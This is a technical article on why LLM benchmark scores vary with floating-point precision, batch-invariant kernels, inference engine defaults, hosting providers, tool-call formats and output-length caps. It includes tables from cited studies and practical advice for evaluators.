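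Both groups propose methods with less overhead. Gond and colleagues generate text with the fast kernels, then recompute it in fixed-size blocks and go back whenever a token differs. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then pad the batch to a constant size while generating the response, so that the fast kernels always use the same order of operations.

### How much benchmark scores change

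Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmarks by running two reasoning models and two standard models in vLLM with greedy decoding. They tested every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32), and ran each of these twelve set-ups in BF16, FP16 and FP32. FP16 is also a 16-bit format, but it is more precise than BF16. They capped output at 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

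The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
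| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points is partly due to the size of the test, since each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points. Still, if an independent coin toss decided the result on each problem, the standard deviation would be √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. Changing the hardware and batch size therefore varied this model's score about as much as coin tosses would, although twelve runs give only a rough estimate. If the two reasoning models' errors were independent, the gap between their scores from one BF16 run each would have a standard deviation of √(9.15² + 4.60²), or about 10 points, so a 10-point lead would be weak evidence that one model was better.

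Response lengths varied even more. For a typical AIME'24 problem in BF16, the standard deviation across set-ups was more than 9,000 tokens for each reasoning model, compared with 211 and 119 for the standard models. Greedy decoding probably contributes, because a single changed token can decide whether a response falls into a repetition loop. Because lengths vary, different responses can be truncated from one run to the next, even at temperature zero with the same cap.

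Higher precision prevents most of these differences by making rounding errors much smaller. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the smallest shift between scores was 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16, and 8,192 times larger in FP16 than in FP32. These ratios match the number of digits each format stores. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses differed on 99.6% of MATH500 questions in BF16 but on only 5.8% in FP32.

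However, full FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it, so all the arithmetic happens in FP32. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and its results were almost as stable, with less than 3.4% of responses diverging.

If there is enough compute, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a temperature above zero, running the benchmark several times, and reporting the mean accuracy, average response length and error bars. If there is only enough compute for one greedy run, they recommend using FP32. Sampling is usually better for comparing models because the repeated runs show how much each score varies. A greedy run in FP32 gives a repeatable score, but it produces only one response to each question.

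### Changed text and changed scores

A different response can still contain the right answer. Verma kept greedy decoding, changed one part of the serving software at a time, and measured how often the response changed separately from how often the answer went from right to wrong or the reverse.

Switching vLLM's attention program from FlashAttention to FlashInfer changed the text of 55% of Qwen3-8B's responses to 256 GSM8K questions. Rerunning with the same program changed fewer than 1%, so the switch caused nearly all of the difference. With a lower cap on output length, the same switch changed 39% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 43% of Mistral-7B's. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, a gap of about six questions, too small to show that either program is better.

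Batch size had a less consistent effect. In one sweep, Qwen3-8B gave a different response from token 58 onward when eight copies of the prompt shared a batch, but not when 32 or 128 did. The difference disappeared when Verma repeated the sweep five times. Two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, varied at least as much as Qwen3-8B. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, gave three or four distinct responses to the same prompt. A small numerical shift might send a token to a different sub-network, but Verma did not record which sub-networks the models used.

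Verma's most detailed test was of prefix caching, which stores the results computed for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. Each model answered five sets of 200 GSM8K questions, first with caching off and then with it on.

| Model | Responses with changed text | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 points |
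| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 points |

Caching changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's responses but only 2.9% of its marks, and the gains and losses almost cancelled out. None of the three models became consistently less accurate.

These small effects are consistent with the large ones on AIME'24. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability q, and that a changed response is like a new independent sample. The probability that the answer goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, is then 2q(1 − q). This is about 2% when q is 0.99, as it might be for an easy word problem, and 50% when q is 0.5. Numerical differences therefore matter most on benchmarks with few questions, many of which the model gets right only some of the time. People often use such benchmarks to compare strong models.

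Verma distinguishes three standards of reproducibility. Bitwise replay requires identical tokens, task-level reproducibility requires scores within a stated tolerance, and statistical reproducibility requires averages that agree within an interval across repeated runs. Someone tracking down a software fault may need bitwise replay, which requires recording everything from the chat template to the GPU driver and the order of requests. Showing that one model is better than another requires only statistical reproducibility.

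### What vLLM and SGLang offer

Both engines now have a mode that makes outputs independent of the batch, but neither turns it on by default. In vLLM, setting the variable VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1 turns it on. An older version of vLLM's *Reproducibility* page called reproducible results from a live server almost impossible, but the current version recommends this mode to get them. When vLLM runs a fixed set of prompts without a server, turning off multiprocessing also makes results reproducible, because it makes the scheduling repeatable.

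vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta. An earlier version of its *Batch Invariance* page listed support only for recent NVIDIA GPUs such as the H100. The current page adds older NVIDIA GPUs and AMD and Intel hardware, and lists tested models from families including DeepSeek, Qwen3, Llama 3 and gpt-oss. vLLM guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and the same version of the software.

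SGLang has a similar option, --enable-deterministic-inference, and a test that should find only one distinct output per prompt. LMSYS ran an early version of that test on Qwen3-8B. Over 50 trials, a single prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. Evaluators should run such a test on their own set-up. In a student report, *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) found that outputs still varied for every small model they tried under vLLM's first version of the feature, although they did not test the model for which vLLM's developers had claimed success.

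Splitting a model across a different number of GPUs can also change its outputs, even with ordinary batch-invariant kernels. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes kernels that give identical results regardless of how many GPUs the model is split across. An evaluator who wants others to reproduce a greedy run on different hardware is therefore better off with FP32 or LayerCast, though a few responses may still differ.

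Deterministic modes also work with sampling, because a fixed seed can make the random draws repeatable. In deterministic mode, SGLang uses a seed of 42 unless the request specifies another, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*. Anyone averaging over several runs therefore needs to give each run its own seed. With the default, sixteen runs would all produce the same responses, and the score would appear to have no uncertainty.

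### A repeatable comparison can still be biased

A deterministic mode helps evaluators measure the effect of a single setting. If an evaluator raises the output cap from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens in normal mode, longer responses stay in the batch for longer, which can change the other responses too. In deterministic mode, responses that had already finished stay identical and truncated ones continue from where they stopped, so any change in the score comes from the truncated responses.

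A deterministic mode makes a greedy score repeatable but not more representative. It fixes one order of addition, and when two tokens are nearly tied, that order may put either token ahead. Suppose two equally good models would each solve any given AIME'24 problem half the time, depending on small numerical differences. A deterministic run fixes the result for every problem, and the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 13 points. Repeating the run will reproduce the same gap exactly, so the evaluator can find out how uncertain the gap is only by changing something, such as the seed (with sampling), the batch size or the questions.

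Systematic errors also repeat in deterministic mode. A model that loses points because of a shared output cap would lose them on the same questions in every run.

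## How much do the inference engine and the hosting provider change the score?

Switching the inference engine usually changes a model's benchmark score by a few percentage points at most, but in one case it changed a score by more than 16 points. The largest differences come from engine defaults, which an evaluator can find and correct. Hosting providers can cause differences just as large, and their software is much harder to inspect.

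### Five engines, the same weights

Pape and colleagues isolated the effect of the engine by keeping everything else the same. They ran five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and used Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. Every run used greedy decoding, FP16 weights, a batch size of one and the same type of GPU. They filled in the chat template themselves so each engine received the same text. The benchmarks were GSM8K, GPQA, LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions).

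The table gives the difference, in points, between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each model.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 1.4 |

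On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% in transformers and 61.9% in Ollama. Llama 3.1 8B also scored lowest in Ollama, with 74.3% against 84.2% in transformers. Excluding Ollama, the gap between the highest and lowest scores falls to 4.9 points for the DeepSeek model and to less than 1 point for Llama. The gaps on GPQA look large partly because the test has only 198 questions, so Qwen3 30B's gap of 5.3 points is a difference of about ten questions.

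The difference in accuracy understates how many answers changed. The DeepSeek model gave different final answers to 27% of the GSM8K questions when run with Ollama instead of transformers, but its scores differed by only 16.6 points. Some changes from right to wrong were offset by changes from wrong to right, and others replaced one wrong answer with another.

In 19 of the 20 combinations of an engine and a benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as in transformers. The exception was GPQA on LMDeploy, where the DeepSeek model beat Qwen3 4B by one question after trailing it by five in transformers. This is reassuring for anyone who runs all their models on one engine, although most of these models' scores were already far apart.

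The ranking is much less reliable when each model runs on a different engine. Llama 3.1 8B beats the DeepSeek model on GSM8K by 5.8 points when both run in transformers and by 12.4 when both run in Ollama. But the DeepSeek model leads by 4.2 points if its transformers score is compared with Llama's Ollama score. This mistake is easy to make when copying scores from two different papers.

No engine is the most accurate for every model, so choosing the most accurate one doesn't solve the problem. Transformers had the best average rank, but it alone scored highest in only 7 of the 20 model-benchmark combinations, and vLLM would rank first if GSM8K were left out. Pape and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the engine before seeing any scores.

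### Defaults that change the prompt or the decoding

Two default settings explain most of the large gaps. One adds a beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of the text. The chat templates for Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek model already include this token, but Ollama added a second one, even with its own prompt formatting turned off. LMDeploy also added a second token for the DeepSeek model. The other setting is Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1.

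Pape and colleagues corrected one default at a time and measured the change in accuracy, in points:

| Correction | Model | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Ollama's extra token | Llama 3.1 8B | +8.3 | +4.5 |
| Remove Ollama's extra token | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| Turn off Ollama's penalty | Llama 3.1 8B | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Turn off Ollama's penalty | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +11.7 | +1.5 |
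| Remove LMDeploy's extra token | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +4.7 | 0.0 |

For Llama, the two Ollama gains on GSM8K add up to 10.0 points, nearly equal to the 9.9-point gap between Ollama and transformers. For the DeepSeek model, they add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so the two effects probably overlap.

Neither default lowered Qwen3 4B's score. Its template uses no beginning-of-sequence token, and turning off the penalty left its GSM8K accuracy at 90.75%. Its lead over the DeepSeek model was therefore 12.4 points in transformers but 28.9 in Ollama. The lead changed even though both models ran in the same engine with identical settings each time, because the defaults lowered only the DeepSeek model's score.

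### Numerical differences between engines

Even when prompts and decoding settings match, small rounding differences remain, like those that make greedy outputs vary between runs. Turning off prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points in Ollama but lowered it by 0.5 in llama.cpp. vLLM and SGLang use CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU operations and replay them together to save time. Turning them off changed GPQA scores by up to 1.5 points in either direction.

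Engines also break ties differently. When two tokens had the same FP16 score, transformers took the one with the lower ID, while LMDeploy took whichever its parallel threads happened to return. Making LMDeploy follow the transformers rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points and left Llama's unchanged.

None of these changes consistently raised or lowered scores, and 3.5 points on GPQA is only seven questions. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, none of them moved a score by more than about 1 point. An evaluator can reasonably treat these differences as noise that shrinks as the benchmark grows, whereas an extra token or a penalty shifts scores systematically.

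The gaps between engines also appeared under other conditions. With sampling at T = 0.7, the spreads on GSM8K were nearly the same as under greedy decoding, as we would expect if the defaults cause most of them. On a different GPU, the DeepSeek model's spread was 17.2 points. Pape and colleagues left Ollama and llama.cpp out of the tests with a batch size of four, and Llama's spread fell to 0.2 points. The DeepSeek model's spread was 4.6 points in those tests, because LMDeploy scored below the other engines by about as much as its extra token lowers the score.

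### How often papers name the engine

Readers of a published comparison often can't tell which engine produced the scores. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five major machine-learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to find 9,018 that ran open-weight text models. A quarter of these (2,257) linked to no code, and only 36% of those named the engine.

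Published code doesn't always identify the software used either. Of the 6,098 papers that linked directly to a GitHub repository, 460 linked to one that was empty, had been deleted or contained only documentation. Another 1,778 had code but no list of the software it needed. The remaining 3,860 papers, 43% of all those surveyed, had both. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the survey did not inspect code hosted elsewhere. Even when a paper lists its software, the engine's defaults remain uncertain if the list omits version numbers.

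### What providers change

Artificial Analysis's repeated test of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, took place in August 2025 and used the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with reasoning effort set to "high". Willison gives the median scores, in percent, from the original test and from an update after some providers had fixed their software:

| Provider | Original test | Updated results |
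|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3 |

CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at "medium" effort. Anyone who tested the model on Azure before the fix would have underestimated its score on this test by about 13 points.

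Providers still differed a year later. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares each provider's endpoint (the address users send requests to) with a reference, the firm's own deployment of the official weights. The index tests tool calling, hard academic questions and recall from long documents. On tool calling, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22%, while the reference scored 37%. On the academic questions, the GLM-5.2 endpoints with the lowest output limits scored no more than half as high as the reference. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference within the margin of error.

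The index averages the three tests equally, so it can partly hide a serious fault in one of them. An endpoint that scores 22% on tool calling reaches only 59% of the reference score on that test, but its overall score is 86% if it matches the reference on the other two. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* treats an endpoint as within range if its 95% confidence interval includes the reference. A wide interval is more likely to include it, so being "within range" does not prove that the endpoint is equally accurate.

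A provider's fault can also be mistaken for a property of the model. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that DeepSeek's R1 often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into its reasoning. His R1 requests had gone through the routing service OpenRouter to the provider Targon. Nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran the experiment with the same code but with Novita as the provider. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. The share of incorrect answers fell from 40% to 29% overall, and from 78% to 48% on the questions where Targon's output had been least legible.

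Jose accepted that a faulty provider had contaminated his results. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both providers stored the weights in the same 8-bit format, so filtering by advertised precision would not have prevented the problem. DeepSeek no longer offered R1 through its own interface, so there was no official deployment to compare them with, but Novita's higher accuracy makes it unlikely that Novita was at fault.

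### Why a routing service needs a fixed provider

Higton and colleagues sent sentences from British party manifestos through OpenRouter to 33 providers at temperature zero. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label in all 100 repeats. On the researchers' own hardware, every repeat matched. A single differing label is enough to exclude a sentence from these percentages, so even 26% is compatible with labels that rarely change. If each label had an independent 1% chance of differing from the usual one, only 37% of sentences would receive the same label every time.

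Averaging over many requests doesn't reliably remove differences between providers. *Not pinning your openrouter provider might invalidate your...*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, notes that OpenRouter doesn't assign providers purely at random. If one goes down, its requests go to the others, so the mix of providers can differ between the models being compared. A higher price doesn't guarantee better quality either. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the most expensive endpoint used 8-bit weights, while a cheaper one used the original 16-bit format.

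Using a single fixed provider ("pinning") removes variation between providers, but that provider can still change its software without notice. Pinning also does not make outputs at temperature zero repeatable, because much of the variation that Higton and colleagues found arose within providers.

### Failed requests and tool calls

Some serving problems change a model's score without changing the text of any successful response. When a request fails, an endpoint may return an empty error message or the wrong status code. If the evaluation script stores this as an empty response and marks it wrong, the model's score drops. Li and colleagues found that endpoints for the same model differ in error handling, context length, supported interfaces and speed, but they did not measure the quality of the answers.

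Tool calling is especially sensitive to the serving software, which has to insert the tool descriptions into the prompt and detect the model's call in its output. Tang and Zheng studied the rejected requests, which a simple count turned into scores of 0%, and also measured how the method of describing the tools affects models that Ollama accepts. They gave each model eight tasks and recorded the average percentage of its turns that contained a valid call.

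| How the model received the tool descriptions | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Through the request's tools field | 60 | 23 |
| Through the tools field and in the prompt | 82 | 82 |
| In the prompt only | 44 | 84 |

Llama leads by 37 points with the first method, ties with the second and trails by 40 with the third. The estimates are rough because there were only eight tasks, but they show that using the same interface for both models can give either one an advantage. Tang and Zheng recommend a fixed interface for comparing models under a standard protocol. Someone who wants to find the best combination of model and server can instead choose the interface that suits each model, and should report it as part of the system.

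### Checking a provider against the original weights

Since the weights are public, an evaluator can run them locally and compare the output with a provider's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical problem. They collect many responses to the same prompts from both sources and test whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

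MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent responses from the reference weights, y and y′ are independent responses from the provider, and E is the average over many such pairs. The Hamming kernel, the version of k that performed best in most of the tests, counts the positions at which two texts match.

Suppose a prompt has a one-character answer. The reference weights give A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the provider gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Two reference responses match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two provider responses with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.56. The squared discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if the provider gave A 80% of the time. To check whether an observed discrepancy could be due to chance, the evaluator can shuffle the labels "reference" and "provider" among the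 responses many times, recalculate the discrepancy each time, and see how often it is at least as large as the observed one.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that a third of the Llama endpoints in Gao and colleagues' audit deviated from the reference weights. A different temperature also changes the output distribution, so a deviation does not necessarily mean that the provider swapped the model or that its answers are worse. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found large distances between deployments of the same model even at a reputable provider, and warns that differences between inference frameworks can produce false results. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that hidden system prompts cause the same problem, and proposes testing which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes.

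Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for legitimate differences in settings. They run the provider's response through the claimed model and calculate

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

where s_t is the negative log probability of the token at position t, and H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of that quantity under the model. A response from the claimed model should have a z near 0, while one from another model often contains improbable tokens and scores much higher. Because the provider's settings shift all the responses together, the method chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the z values closest to zero. It then counts how many responses still exceed 3. If the count is higher than almost any set of legitimate settings would produce, the endpoint fails.

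Mei and colleagues tested endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on the 26 endpoints that followed the requested temperature and had no known 4-bit weights or added system prompt. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It almost never detected one version of the previous Qwen release in long responses. Endpoints with 4-bit weights also passed when responses were short, so a pass does not confirm the precision of the weights. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) similarly found in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that detecting 4-bit weights depends on the model and the prompts.

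Mei and colleagues found that 6 of the 36 endpoints they checked ignored the temperature setting, which may be the most useful finding for evaluators. An earlier study of theirs also found that the model developer's own endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an endpoint uses the settings they request, even when the developer runs it.

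Developers have begun to publish tests for such faults. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, traced many reports of strange benchmark scores to the wrong decoding settings. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, its interface now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode, so it can't be used for greedy decoding. Moonshot's Vendor Verifier first checks that an endpoint enforces the right parameters, then runs tests that expose particular faults. One of these is AIME 2025, chosen because long responses reveal caching errors and quantization damage that short ones hide. The full set took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers.

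An earlier version for Kimi K2 focused on tool calls. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes how it sends Moonshot's prompts to another endpoint and compares the finish reasons and tool calls with the official results. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot's API made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests with no formatting errors, while tool calling was broken in the default set-up of vLLM 0.11.0. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it benefits when other providers look worse, but anyone can rerun the published tests.

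An evaluator can also measure the effect on the score directly by running part of the benchmark on both the provider and a reference. If a fraction d of the n questions are right on one and wrong on the other, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of roughly √(d/n). With 500 questions and 10% of them changing, the standard error is 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect a fault like Azure's but not a loss of 1 point.

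### Setting up the comparison

All the models should run on the same version of the same engine, unless the aim is to compare complete systems. If one model needs a different engine, the evaluator should first check that each engine matches transformers for the model it runs. When a rival model's score comes from another paper and its engine is unknown, Pape and colleagues recommend rerunning the model.

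The prompts have to match token for token, because the engine can add a token to text that looks the same. With a local engine, the evaluator can print the token IDs that reach the model and compare them with the output of the developer's own tokenizer and template. Providers rarely reveal the IDs, but many report the number of prompt tokens, so the evaluator can detect an added beginning-of-sequence token from a difference of one. Gao and colleagues used these counts to find that the providers' prompts did not match the standard Llama 3.1 template, which inserts the current date.

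The evaluator should set the temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties, reasoning effort and output cap explicitly, even where the default seems right. Neutral values are 1 for a repetition penalty and 0 for a presence penalty. A short test can show whether the settings work. Mei and colleagues sent 20 prompts at T = 0 and T = 1 and checked whether the first 16 tokens varied more at the higher temperature. Sending the same problems at medium and high reasoning effort would have exposed Azure's fault, since the responses should differ in length.

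With hosted models, the evaluator should pin one provider, turn off automatic switching to others and save the provider's name with every response. Alternating between the models' requests, instead of finishing one model before starting the next, makes it less likely that a change in the provider's software affects only one model. The evaluator should retry requests that are rejected, time out or return an empty response before calculating accuracy, report these failures in their own category, and give a model no score if the server refuses every request.

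Finally, the evaluator should repeat the comparison on a second engine to see how much the gap between the models changes. Qwen3 4B leads the DeepSeek model by 12.4 points in transformers and 12.2 in SGLang, which is good evidence that the engine isn't responsible for the lead. In Ollama the lead would be 28.9 points, and a change that large is a reason to look for a difference in the prompts or penalties before reporting either number.

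Transformers is a useful second engine, but it is slow. Qwen3 30B generated about 12 tokens per second in Transformers, compared with 137 in SGLang. A random subset of the questions is usually enough to check whether switching engines changes the gap between two models' scores. If 5% of each model's answers are marked differently after the switch, the change in the gap has a standard error of about √(0.10/300), or 1.8 points, with 300 questions.

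## How does an output limit change measured accuracy?

The same output limit can affect two models' measured accuracy differently, even when they run on the same engine with matching prompts and settings. The effect depends on how often each model's responses reach the limit and on how the scoring program treats unfinished text.

### Splitting a score by whether the response finished

For a cap of b tokens, let F(b) be the share of responses that finish within the cap, so the truncation rate is 1 − F(b). Let a_c be the accuracy among completed responses and a_t the accuracy among truncated ones. Every response is either completed or truncated, so the overall accuracy is

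Acc(b) = F(b)·a_c + (1 − F(b))·a_t

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, used this formula to explain why turning on a model's reasoning can lower its score. They ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K questions with greedy decoding, once with thinking on and once with it off. At a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of the thinking responses finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the other 62.6%, the scoring program marked 31.8% as right. The formula gives

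0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

With thinking off, the same model scored 93.1% at the same cap, because its responses averaged only 152 tokens and nearly all finished. The thinking responses that finished were highly accurate, but they came mostly from questions that needed little reasoning.

It may seem odd that nearly a third of the truncated responses counted as right. The scoring program looked for an answer marker and, if it found none, took the last number in the text, which was sometimes the right answer even in an unfinished solution. These responses contributed 0.626 × 31.8%, or 19.9 points. If every truncated response counted as wrong, the score would be 37.0%. (It could be as high as 41%, because Nie and colleagues treated a response as completed only if it used less than 95% of the cap. Another 3.9% of responses stopped between that point and the cap.)

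Nie and colleagues also report that accuracy falls below 6% without the last-number rule, and they attribute this to truncation. But only 6.1% of the responses contained an answer marker, while 37.4% finished. Most of the completed responses must therefore have relied on the last-number rule too, so the fall below 6% is weak evidence about the effect of truncation.

The value of a_t also depends on whether the evaluator gives the model another chance to answer, so two evaluators could truncate the same responses at the same cap and report quite different scores. On 106 of the harder problems in MATH-500, every response generated with thinking on reached a cap of 1,024 tokens. Scoring the unfinished text gave an accuracy of 10.4%. When Nie and colleagues passed the unfinished reasoning back to the same model, with thinking off and a separate token allowance for the answer, accuracy rose to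 35.8%.

### How a higher cap can reverse the order

A higher cap helps thinking mode much more than non-thinking mode, because far more of its responses are waiting for room to finish. These are Nie and colleagues' scores for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

| Benchmark and cap | Thinking off | Thinking on | Lead with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 256 tokens | 87.5 | 18.0 | 69.5 |
| GSM8K, 512 tokens | 93.1 | 56.9 | 36.2 |
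| MATH-500, 2,048 tokens | 68.4 | 54.8 | 13.6 |
| MATH-500, 4,096 tokens | 68.6 | 71.0 | −2.4 |

On GSM8K, the two modes reach about the same accuracy with a 2,048-token limit. On the harder MATH-500 problems, thinking mode moves ahead only at 4,096 tokens. The exact limit at which it takes the lead is uncertain, because a 2.4-point lead amounts to only 12 questions. In a separate run on different hardware, thinking mode scored 44.0% at 2,048 tokens instead of 54.8%.

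The formula also gives the share of responses that must finish before thinking mode catches up. If N is the accuracy with thinking off, setting Acc(b) equal to N and solving for F(b) gives

F(b) = (N − a_t) / (a_c − a_t)

With the GSM8K values at 512 tokens, this is (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8), or 91%. The estimate is rough because a_c and a_t change as the cap rises and harder questions move into the completed group. Still, it shows that a truncation rate of 20% or 30% can be enough to make the more capable mode score lower than the other.

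The same thing can happen when comparing two different models. With thinking on and a cap of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9% on GSM8K and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 59.6%. At 1,024 tokens, almost all of the DeepSeek model's responses finished, but its score rose only to 63.8%. Qwen3-8B reached about 93% at 2,048 tokens. The DeepSeek model therefore leads by about 3 points at 512 tokens but trails by nearly 30 when both models have room to finish. Its small lead may come from the scoring method, since Nie and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model a short extra pass to state an answer when its response was incomplete.

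A short cap can also make a newer, larger model look worse at arithmetic than an older, smaller one. At 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4% with thinking on, 38 points below Qwen3-8B, even though it scored slightly higher with thinking off (95.5% against 93.1%). Fewer than 1% of the larger model's thinking responses finished. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 87.5% with thinking on, still below the 98.0% it scored with thinking off.

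### When raising the cap stops helping

Verma increased the cap in steps for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, with thinking off, and kept the weights, prompts, decoding and scoring rule the same:

| Cap, tokens | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

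With an output limit of 8 tokens, the model answered one of 1,319 questions correctly. Most of the improvement came between 128 and 512 tokens, as the limit became long enough for a typical response. At 256 tokens, accuracy was 51.55% but only 40.8% of responses finished, so at least 10.7 percentage points must have come from truncated responses. Some of these had probably stated the answer before reaching the limit.

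A second sweep extended the output limit to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy was 93.25% at 1,024 tokens and 93.18% at 4,096, and only seven final answers changed. The average response length rose by about 1%, from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, because most responses ended long before either limit. A high limit therefore adds little computation on average to a run like this one, although a few very long responses can still delay it.

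How high a cap must be to avoid lowering accuracy depends on the prompt as well as the model. With thinking off and a cap of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 51.55% on GSM8K in Verma's test and 87.5% in Nie and colleagues'. Responses averaged about 290 tokens in Verma's runs with higher caps and about 150 in Nie and colleagues' runs, probably because the prompts differed. An evaluator who copies a cap from another paper but not its prompt may therefore truncate far more responses than that paper did.

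The share of responses that reach an output limit also depends on the benchmark. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) capped eight open-weight models at 32,768 tokens and sampled eight responses to each problem at a temperature of 0.6. On MATH-500, 0.08% to 0.88% of responses reached the cap, depending on the model. On a set of 90 AIME problems, 0.28% to 11.39% did. The table shows five of the models, with accuracy calculated over all responses.

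| Model and mode | Average AIME response, tokens | Truncated, MATH-500 | Truncated, AIME | Accuracy, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 16,058 | 0.55% | 9.17% | 72.2% |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 17,983 | 0.55% | 11.39% | 70.8% |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 15,914 | 0.30% | 10.28% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 5,005 | 0.88% | 6.81% | 19.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1,911 | 0.08% | 0.28% | 23.9% |

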